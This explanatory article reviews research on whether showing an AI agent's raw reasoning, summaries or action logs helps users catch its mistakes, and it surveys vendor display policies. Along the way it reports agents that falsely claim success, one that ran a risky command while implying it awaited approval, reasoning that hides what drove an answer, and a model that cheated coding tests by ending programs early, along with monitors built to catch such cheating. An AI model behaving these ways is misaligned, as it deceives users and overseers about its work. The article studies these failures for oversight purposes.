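# Does Showing an AI Agent's Reasoning Help Users Catch Its Mistakes?

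## Agents, reasoning displays and how catching a mistake is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, an agent can open pages, fill in forms, change documents and spend money. Before each step, the model usually writes some text about what to do next, and many products show users part of it while the agent works. A user who follows this text might notice a mistake in time to prevent harm. Experiments can test how often ordinary users do this, and whether they would do as well with a summary or the result alone. The experiments are hard to compare unless it is clear what users saw and what counted as catching a mistake.

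### One task, three displays

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had twelve employees of a large technology firm ask an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research program in which a model operates a browser while a person watches. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right figure.

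How visible such a guess is depends on the display. Raw reasoning is the model's unedited intermediate text, which researchers also call the chain of thought or reasoning trace. In an invented example, it might include paragraphs about menus, opening hours and membership tiers, and among them a line like "no youth price here, I'll assume $25". A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the raw reasoning, usually written by a second model. In the same example, it might read, "Compared ticket and membership prices and calculated the saving over four visits." This summary omits the guess, though a different one could have included it. A bare answer gives the user a dollar figure and no reasoning.

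Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, built all three displays for a set of hard exam problems. In the raw reasoning for a calculus question they reproduce, the model applies a symmetry rule, writes "But wait", and derives the rule again from scratch. The summary, which a second model had to keep under 250 words, gives the rule and the result but leaves out the hesitation. The omission did no harm because the answer was right. In the aquarium task, a similar omission could remove the only sign of the guess, and most leading vendors now show summaries.

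An action log differs from a display of reasoning in that it lists what the agent did, such as pages opened, clicks and files changed. Products tend to mix the two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent's record as tool calls and their results, with commentary in ordinary language in between. The word "trace" is also used inconsistently. Palod and colleagues use it for raw reasoning, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use it for everything on the screen, including plans, descriptions of actions and screenshots. The distinction matters in practice. One of the aquarium participants, who also had the agent order a pizza, read in the written record that three items were in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an agent's written account of its own checking "a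 narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

The aquarium figure is a wrong answer, and the family can look up the youth price later and lose only time. If they had told the agent to buy whichever option was cheaper, the same guess would have led to a payment, possibly a nonrefundable one.

Agents that act therefore need a different kind of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, in which someone stops or changes a single output before it causes harm, from slower kinds, in which people review many outputs and then fix the system. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people sometimes stop a web agent before anything has gone wrong to prevent mistakes they could not undo, particularly on tasks that earlier errors had forced them to repeat. Magentic-UI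 asks for approval before any irreversible step. But agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and interrupting one that was about to do so wastes the user's time. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs and records when each began, whether there was a visible sign of recognition, and whether the agent recovered.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior. It differs from trust, which is a state of mind, and someone in a hurry may accept an answer they do not much trust. Their definition also covers giving the AI a task it should not have had, which a reasoning display can do little about.

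### Five conditions for a display to prevent harm

In Gaube and colleagues' account, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the person watching is, and whether the available interventions work. With a reasoning display, the person has to take in information from the model's text and then use it to make a decision, so it helps to divide the process more finely than they do.

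1. The mistake leaves a sign in the raw reasoning. A model that writes that it is assuming a price has left one. A model that misreads the price and copies it down with confidence may not have. Much here depends on faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the output.
2. The sign survives into what the product displays. Unedited reasoning meets this condition automatically and a summary may not.
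3. The user reads that part of the display.
4. The user recognizes the sign as a mistake. "I'll assume $25" can look like common sense.
5. The user acts in time. One aquarium participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

A user catches a mistake only if all five conditions hold, so their chances multiply. In an invented example, 70% of mistakes leave a sign, 80% of those signs reach the screen, and users read half of the signs shown, recognize 60% of those they read, and act in time on half of those they recognize. Users would then catch about 8% of mistakes.

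0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.084

The display would stop 84 out of 1,000 mistakes, or about 8%, although the rate at no single step looks very low. Each rate is a share of the mistakes that got through the previous step, so multiplying five averages from five unrelated studies would be wrong.

By the same arithmetic, if the other three figures stay the same, whether raw reasoning or a summary works better depends on how many signs of a mistake survive and how much people read. Raw reasoning keeps every sign, but if people read only 30% of it, they stop 6.3% of mistakes. If a summary keeps 60% of the signs and people read 70% of those, they stop 8.8%. If the summary keeps only 40% of the signs, they stop 5.9%, which is less than with raw reasoning.

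None of these percentages measures the benefit of the display, because people also catch mistakes without one. A $2,000 saving on aquarium tickets, for example, looks wrong without any explanation. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants went to the final result first, and some looked further only if something in it seemed off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users stop 20% of mistakes when they see only the answer. If the display's 8% is independent of this, the total rises to about 27%. But explanations can also increase overreliance. If a plausible account of the work made people check the result half as often, the total would be about 18%. Users would then stop fewer mistakes than they would without the display, even though it revealed some they would otherwise have missed. Measuring a display's benefit therefore requires a comparison with a group who saw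 only the answer.

### What to count

Two rates describe how well users catch mistakes. The catch rate is the share of the AI's mistakes that the user marks as mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the user marks as mistakes. Both are needed because a user who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no benefit from the agent. Neither rate covers the last of the five conditions. In the aquarium task, three of six users noticed the guessed price, a 50% catch rate in a tiny sample, but nobody got the right answer.

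Studies often report how much users say they trust the system, or overall accuracy, which is the share of all outputs that users judge correctly, rather than how often users catch mistakes. The table uses invented figures for an agent that gets 90 outputs right and 10 wrong to show how both measures can mislead. The last column shows a measure explained below.

| What users do | Trust rating (1–7) | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
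|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 6.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Spot some of the mistakes | 5.0 | 87% | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Reject 60% of outputs, right or wrong | 2.5 | 42% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Users who accept everything score highest on trust and accuracy but catch no mistakes. Their 90% accuracy comes from the agent's reliability. With a near-perfect AI, people who believe every answer are nearly always right, and every display appears to work. To avoid this problem, Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. The users in the bottom row reject outputs indiscriminately and still catch as many mistakes as those above them, so a catch rate reported alone can be misleading.

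Asking people how well they are doing is not a very useful way to measure whether they catch mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes a twelve-person study of everyday AI use, found that users are often unaware of lapses in their oversight. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display with another twelve people, participants' confidence rose but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

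### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, to people overseeing AI. Accuracy combines how well users distinguish right answers from wrong ones with how readily they accept answers, and the theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the user, who accepts it if it seems sound enough. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem as sound as some right ones. A user who lowers the cut-off therefore accepts more of both. To accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the user has to see a bigger difference between them.

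The measure of that difference is d′ (say "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula, which for accepting and rejecting an AI's answers reads:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In the middle row of the table, users accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. Calculating d′ as z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate) gives the same number.

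The position of the cut-off has its own measure, the criterion c, which is minus the average of the two z values in the formula. Below zero, the user leans towards accepting. (Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the "yes" response, so in their work a negative c is a lean towards rejecting.)

A study by Palod and colleagues shows why the separation matters. They gave one group the raw reasoning and another a two-sided explanation, which argues both for and against the AI's answer. Each group judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The raw-reasoning group accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, while the two-sided group accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. That makes d′ 0.57 for raw reasoning and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, a gap too small to count as a difference with about 25 people in each group. The criterion was −0.39 for raw reasoning and −0.19 for the two-sided explanation.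 These figures suggest that the two groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and that the raw-reasoning group was readier to accept an answer. Palod and colleagues make a stronger claim, that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Even so, accepting fewer wrong answers may be worthwhile for a user with money at stake.

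Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift in 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI help and the group without. But people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not protect them from the shift.

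A more detailed account of an agent's work can also lead an auditor to reject correct answers. Chen and colleagues had five AI models, not people, audit restaurant recommendations, and varied the detail in the account that came with them. The models caught nearly every planted error regardless of the level of detail. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

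Designers can tell what to fix if they know whether users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has changed, or only their cut-off for accepting an answer. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their cut-off for calling an item faulty moves. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. A lean towards accepting is not always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that taking more of the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

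The d′ measure is independent of the cut-off only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which a plain yes-or-no test cannot check. It also has no finite value for a participant who rejects all four wrong answers in an eight-question test, because that participant has accepted 0% of them and z of zero is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each number of answers, which turns 0 out of 4 into 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. With so few questions per person, this correction can change an individual's score considerably, so d′ is more reliable for comparing groups than for ranking individuals.

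## What current products show users of a model's reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer summaries of their main models' reasoning but do not let people read the raw reasoning. Software built on their recent models usually gets a summary only if its developer asks for one. People can read the raw reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Agent products also show plans, progress notes and records of what the agent did, and some show these without any reasoning.

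### From the model to the screen

Raw reasoning is often long and sometimes nearly unreadable. OpenAI tells developers that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of the text resembles ordinary speech, like the "But wait" in the calculus problem that Palod and colleagues used. But Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reproduces a passage in which GPT-5.5, working on a web page's code, writes, "Need maybe not need. We'll replace entire app.css." A user would struggle to tell a mistake in such text from its normal style.

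The vendor has to keep the reasoning because an agent needs it to continue after a step such as opening a web page. OpenAI and Google can store it on their own servers, or encrypt it and send it to the developer's program, which returns it with the next request. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, describes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning attached to each reasoning block. The complete reasoning may therefore pass through a customer's computer in a form that only the vendor is meant to read. Developers do learn how many tokens it contained, because they pay for them.

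At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. For OpenAI's o3-mini, a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) said that the model itself reviews the raw reasoning, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement, Google's summaries organize the reasoning under headers and include information about actions such as tool use, so they are partly an action log.

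The model does not use the summary in its own reasoning. In a 2025 forum thread, *Massive Regression*, a Google staff member called Gemini's summaries "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasons with the full text. A user who notices an error in a summary therefore can't correct it by editing the summary, and has to stop the agent or send it a new instruction.

Summaries can be much shorter than the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's reported token counts that GPT-5 mini wrote an average of about 3,218 tokens of reasoning per problem and returned summaries of about 688, roughly a fifth as long. In the paper's example, a problem about two vectors, the summary gives the order of the steps and includes the sentence "I want to make sure each step is clear and makes sense", but it contains no intermediate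 results. On easy questions, the summary can be longer than the answer. In OpenAI's example for developers, which asks for the capital of France, a 74-word summary accompanies a six-word answer.

An interface can show a summary of the model's reasoning, hide it behind a click or leave it out. Vendors make that choice in their own apps, and developers make it in products that use the models through an API (programming interface). Anthropic suggests leaving the reasoning out when a product does not display it, because the answer then starts to arrive sooner. The how-to site AllThings.How warns that if a product has been showing reasoning as it arrives, the same setting will look to users like a long pause.

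Developers who ask for reasoning summaries do not always get them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer reported receiving them about a quarter of the time. Another had a language model write "fake" reasoning whenever the summary came back empty, so users of that product were sometimes reading an account written by a model with no access to the original reasoning. According to a later reply, OpenAI knew of the gaps, which occurred particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests do, and its GPT-5 models had an improved process.

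### Apps, coding tools and the API

The same model can show more or less of its reasoning depending on the product. Vendors design consumer apps for people who mostly want an answer, and decide how much reasoning those users see. Users of a coding tool can inspect the changed files, which can matter more than an account of how the agent arrived at them. The API lets developers choose among settings, but Anthropic states that none of them returns the raw reasoning. Several of its recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, so users can't reliably get it by asking.

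For a time, Google treated these audiences separately. It removed raw reasoning from its API but kept it in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models, because developers found it useful. The staff member in *Massive Regression* argued that summaries were still better for the Gemini app, which Google was building as a general assistant.

### How the displays changed from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its main models since it introduced o1 on September 12, 2024. At launch, it showed a model-generated summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor unedited reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that this had disadvantages, which it tried to partly offset by training the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. Developers using the API did not get even a summary at first, and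 Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that they were paying for reasoning tokens they could not see.

On February 6, 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning. The earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*. The new text was still a summary, though Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called it "a big step closer" to the raw reasoning. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that the change followed the release of DeepSeek-R1, a rival model from China whose reasoning users could read. The timing suggests that competition may have played a part.

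OpenAI applies the same policy on raw reasoning to GPT-6.2 Astra, its current top model. The API returns only the answer unless the developer requests a summary of the reasoning. For its latest models, OpenAI may require the developer's organization to verify its identity before it can get summaries.

Anthropic at first showed the full text of its models' reasoning, then reduced what it showed in two steps. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. The version names in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* date Claude 3.7 Sonnet to February 2025 and the first Claude 4 models to May 2025. Summaries remained the default through Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and their first few lines were more detailed than the rest. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, including Claude Fable 5.2,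 the API has returned an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. Users of products that request it may notice no difference.

On May 23, 2025, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would return "thought summaries" through the Gemini API, where raw reasoning had been missing for some months. The same summaries replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, and some users there protested the loss of the full text. A Google staff member replied, agreeing that raw reasoning had clear value and saying the company could explore bringing it back. The staff member also predicted that raw reasoning might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning.

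The full reasoning text has not been restored to the Gemini API. Google's guide *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash but not Gemini 4, describes only summaries for developers. It also warns that a summary may be missing, for example when the request was simple or the model's intermediate work consisted of images.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can read everything it generates. The model learns in training to mark which part of its output is reasoning and which is the answer. For example, gpt-oss puts its reasoning in a channel called "analysis", according to *What is reasoning*. The surrounding software controls whether that channel is displayed. ITdaily's *OpenAI shows clearer thought process of its o3-mini model* reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. R1's reasoning averaged about 6,131 tokens, or several thousand words, per problem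 in the set that Zhang and colleagues used.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. Its API documentation includes a field for raw reasoning text, and a developer who asked about the field in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* learned that gpt-oss gives full access. OpenAI exposes reasoning in some models and hides it in others, so hiding it is a policy choice.

The table gives the most recent dated information on each display. The entries for consumer apps are older than those for APIs, and vendors can change an app's display without changing the API.

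| Vendor | Product | As of | Shown by default | What can be opened or requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT with o3-mini | February 2025 | Answer and detailed summary | No raw reasoning |
| OpenAI | API, GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | Answer | Summary, if the developer requests it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT with GPT-6 Pro | October 2026 | Answer and progress of any parallel agents | Completed tasks, showing what each agent did |
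| Anthropic | API, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on | Late 2026 | Answer and summary | No raw reasoning |
| Anthropic | API, Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | Answer | Summary or progress notes, if the developer requests them |
| Google | Gemini app | May 2025 | Answer and summary | No raw reasoning |
| Google | API, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Late 2026 | Answer | Summary, if the developer requests it |
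| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | Answer and raw reasoning | Nothing is hidden |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (open-weight) | August 2025 | Depends on the software running it | All raw reasoning |

### What agents show besides reasoning

Some agents present a plan before they start. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on March 5, 2026, could do this in ChatGPT so that users could redirect it while it was still working. A plan can expose a misunderstanding of the request. If the aquarium agent had planned for five visits instead of four, the family could have corrected it immediately. But the plan would not have revealed the guessed youth price, because the agent learned only later that it could not find the real one.

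Progress notes can cover problems that arise during the work. Several recent Claude models can write one just before using a tool, describing what they have found and what they will do next. In an example from Anthropic, a coding agent investigating a login test that fails after an hour writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", then names the file it is about to edit. A beta setting dated August 2026 lets a product hide the reasoning and show only these notes, as a status line for each step.

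A note before an action could give the user a chance to object, but only if the note appears and the user has time to read it. The model can skip any note, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool use and at higher effort settings, where a user might most need help following the work. The user sees a summary of the note, normally a sentence or two long. Anthropic tells developers to expect a pause of several seconds, but the pause comes before the note appears, so the developer's program has to delay the action to give the user time to respond.

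OpenAI has a similar message type called "commentary" for updates, such as when the agent says it will inspect some logs. If a developer's program loses the "commentary" label, it can treat an update as the final answer. A user could then think the agent has finished when it has only said what it plans to do.

Users can check an agent's own account against its action logs and screenshots. Magentic-UI, the browser agent in the aquarium study, shows both alongside its approval requests, and a look at its browser window would have revealed the miscounted pizza order. Magentic-UI is a research program, but ordinary products have similar features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a change of October 16, 2026, that lets GPT-6 Pro divide a task among several agents. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open a completed task to see what each one did.

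Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives programmers a more exact record. Its code review feature pairs a summary of a proposed change with a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Because the diff records the change itself, a programmer can check the summary against it and ask Codex to explain any part. Programmers have been able to steer Codex while it works since at least the GPT-5.3-Codex model of February 2026. But they can also run tasks in the cloud that continue while their computer is asleep. There may be nobody watching the progress notes during those tasks, which leaves the diff to check afterward.

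OpenAI's "dots," launched on September 29, 2026, are agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. Users give a dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do without asking, and the dot can bring results back for review. The launch note mentions these controls but no display of reasoning. On October 28, OpenAI began letting some U.S. subscribers exchange texts with their dots, which can also send updates unprompted. A user who is away when a dot acts in a connected app can't stop it by reading its reasoning as it appears, and so has to rely heavily on the limits set beforehand.

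Since October 7, 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ordinary chats while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings later. Users wait less, but they might act on the first part of an answer before the model finishes reasoning that would have changed it.

### How often people read the reasoning

None of these vendors appears to have published a figure for how often users open or read the reasoning. The closest thing to one is the Google staff member's remark in *Massive Regression* that the percentage of people "who will or do read" the raw reasoning in the Gemini app is "very small". This is weak evidence because the staff member was defending a decision to remove that text, mixed a forecast with an observation, and was discussing a general chat app in 2025 rather than an agent spending someone's money. The remark also doesn't cover how many people read summaries,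 which are shorter.

If the share really is very small, it limits how much any improvement to the text can help. In the invented example from the previous section, users shown raw reasoning stopped 6.3% of mistakes when they read 30% of the signs in it. If they read only 5%, they would stop about 1% of mistakes, even though the display still contained every sign.

An overall rate of how often users open the reasoning could still mislead in either direction. Some participants in the aquarium study looked at the details only when something in the result seemed wrong. Such users might rarely open the reasoning but still do so in many of the cases where it could help. They would also leave it closed whenever a wrong result looked plausible, as a guessed ticket price can. To distinguish these possibilities, a vendor would have to report separately how often people open the reasoning when the agent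 has made a mistake and when it has not.

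## Whether a mistake appears in the reasoning text

The first two of the five conditions are that a mistake leaves a sign in the raw reasoning and that a summary keeps that sign.

### The signs that different mistakes leave

The table sorts agents' mistakes by the sign they leave in raw reasoning. The examples are invented and use the aquarium task.

| Mistake | Example | Could a reader find it in the raw reasoning alone? |
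|---|---|---|
| Stated false assumption | The agent writes that it will assume a youth price of $25 | Yes |
| Skipped step | The agent never checks whether the two-year-old needs a ticket | Only if the reader knows the step was necessary |
| Misread page | The page lists $35 and the agent writes $25 | No, the reader needs the page |
| Action that departs from the plan | The agent writes that it will only compare prices, then buys the passes | No, the reader needs the action log |
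| False claim of success | The payment fails and the agent reports that it bought the passes | Sometimes, if the earlier reasoning mentions the trouble |

Even a stated assumption helps only a reader who knows or suspects that it is false. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly followed its plan for editing a document, although the plan assumed the wrong styles. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.99 when the same agent received the right content. Software that monitored the run for odd behavior had nothing to detect. Someone who knew how the document should look could have found the error in the plan.

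Skipped steps are harder to find than stated mistakes because the text contains no wrong sentence for the reader to notice. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 agent runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and poor checking of results were more common than slips in carrying out an action. Readers can often see a bad plan in the text, but they have to notice for themselves that the agent never made a check.

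### Reasoning that omits what decided the answer

The table assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this assumption by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so users can't treat length as a sign that the text shows what influenced the answer.

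An agent could be swayed in the same way by a "best value" label beside the annual pass, then write an ordinary price comparison that never mentions the label. A user would find nothing wrong with the comparison. The models in Anthropic's experiment could follow a hint without writing about it, but calculating a family's savings takes several steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A guessed price used in a long calculation is therefore more likely to appear in the text than a bias towards one option.

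Du and colleagues also measured how much each step of the written reasoning contributed to the answer. They cut off a small model's reasoning after every step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as mattering if that share changed markedly and stayed changed. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that mattered, compared with only 15% when the prompt included a hint. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given a hint, but in most cases the hint had already determined the answer.

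The problem persists in larger, newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a change OpenAI introduced shifted the model's answers to a set of health questions, while the reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed less than one might expect.

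If the reasoning seems incomplete, a user might ask the agent to explain itself. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that this works badly. They inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, which reliably changed the answers, and then asked the models why their answers had changed. Across 30,000 follow-ups, the models left out the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. The experiment tested these after-the-fact explanations, not the raw reasoning, where a reader could have seen the inserted hint.

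A reader would still have to pick out the line that exposes the mistake. In one geometry problem that Du and colleagues reproduce, the model twice wrote a line beginning "Alternatively, maybe" and then questioned its own work. The wording of the two lines doesn't show which one mattered. The first made no difference, but the second exposed a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

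Du and colleagues asked other language models to find such steps from the text, and the best of them scored about a ninth of what was achievable. Models trained for the job did better on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked in the top 0.5% really mattered, compared with 8% to 16% in responses that ended in a right answer. The higher figure is encouraging for someone looking for mistakes, though a step can matter without being mistaken. The trained models may also have relied on a shortcut, because the step that matters in a wrong response is often the line that states the final answer. The test involved no human readers.

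### Agents that write one thing and do another

An agent can describe a danger accurately and still mislead a reader about what it will do. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, built BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 computer tasks in which an agent should not simply carry on towards the goal. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files with a setting that in fact lets everyone read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one. It added that the command was the next step "if you still want to proceed", but ran it in the same turn. A user reading this text would reasonably think the agent was waiting for a reply.

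In other examples from BLIND-ACT, the mistake is easier to spot in the reasoning text. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but that it would go ahead because the user had asked. The action matched the text, so a user who read the text in time could have stopped the action. In another task, GPT-4.1 opened a file containing a death threat, repeated the threat in its text, and then worked out where to click to copy it. GPT-4.1 did not describe the threat as a problem, but almost any person reading the text would see it as one.

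Shayegani and colleagues give examples of the gap between text and action but do not count how often it occurs. Their main figure is the share of tasks in which the agent set out to pursue a goal it should have questioned, which averaged 80.8% across nine models. Agents fully carried out the undesired behavior in 41.3% of tasks. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked such behavior, and the models are now more than a year old, so neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

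Kumar and colleagues counted a more ordinary kind of failure. They ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and it fully solved 290 of them. In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent ended by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. A user who relied on its final report would therefore have accepted nearly every failure. In six of the other failures the agent ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped it in the last one. The agent had a way to report failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

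The agent's reasoning was much more informative than its report. During one failed run the agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In another it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible. It ended both runs by marking the task as done. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for sixteen such patterns, including "not working" and "different approach". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones.

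A reader who treated any such phrase as a warning would catch 83% of failed runs and wrongly flag 45% of successful ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, well above the chance level of zero. But because successes were four times as common as failures, about two-thirds of the warnings would be false. Counting the phrases would help, since failed runs contained 25.6 on average and successful runs 3.5, though part of that difference arises because failed runs were 2.4 times as long.

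Phrases like these appear when an agent struggles, but some agents fail without struggling, and 12 of the 71 failed runs contained none of the patterns. Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that combined the phrases with other measures, such as unexpected changes on the screen. At a setting that gave false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs, it detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks. The failures it missed were typically short runs that had little repetition and ended with a confident claim of success. The alarm would probably also miss a guessed ticket price, although the guess might appear in the reasoning text.

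These results come from one agent on one benchmark, and benchmark verdicts can be wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, either because the scoring rejected a valid solution or because the task was broken. At that rate, about 11 of the 71 failures would not be real. Even if the agent had correctly claimed success in all 11, it would still have wrongly claimed success in 53 of the remaining 60.

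### Machine readers and hurried people

The best evidence that raw reasoning contains useful signs comes from experiments in which one model reads another's. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. A second model, the monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and 95% when it also read the reasoning. In OpenAI's 2026 tests of Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

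So the reasoning often holds information that the actions do not, but a person may be less able than a monitor to use it. A monitor reads every word of every run equally closely, while someone watching an agent buy tickets may read a few lines. Monitors are also told what to look for. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor answers a specific question about what the agent did. The model that judged BLIND-ACT runs received a note on each task describing the behavior to watch for, and with that help it agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. A user has no such note and may not have considered that the youth price could be missing.

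Cheating is also easier to find in reasoning text than an honest mistake, because a model that plans to get around a test often writes about the plan, while one that misreads a price has no plan to describe. A 95% catch rate for cheating is therefore weak evidence that even a machine reader would catch misread prices.

Some reasoning is too difficult for its reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail on a faithful text because the task is too hard for it, and that researchers should state which kind of reader they tested. In its security experiment, a panel of language models performed poorly even with the reference answer. Long reasoning can cause errors even when the reader is strong. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, confused the order of events in a long piece of reasoning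 when judging whether an agent had obtained approval before running code.

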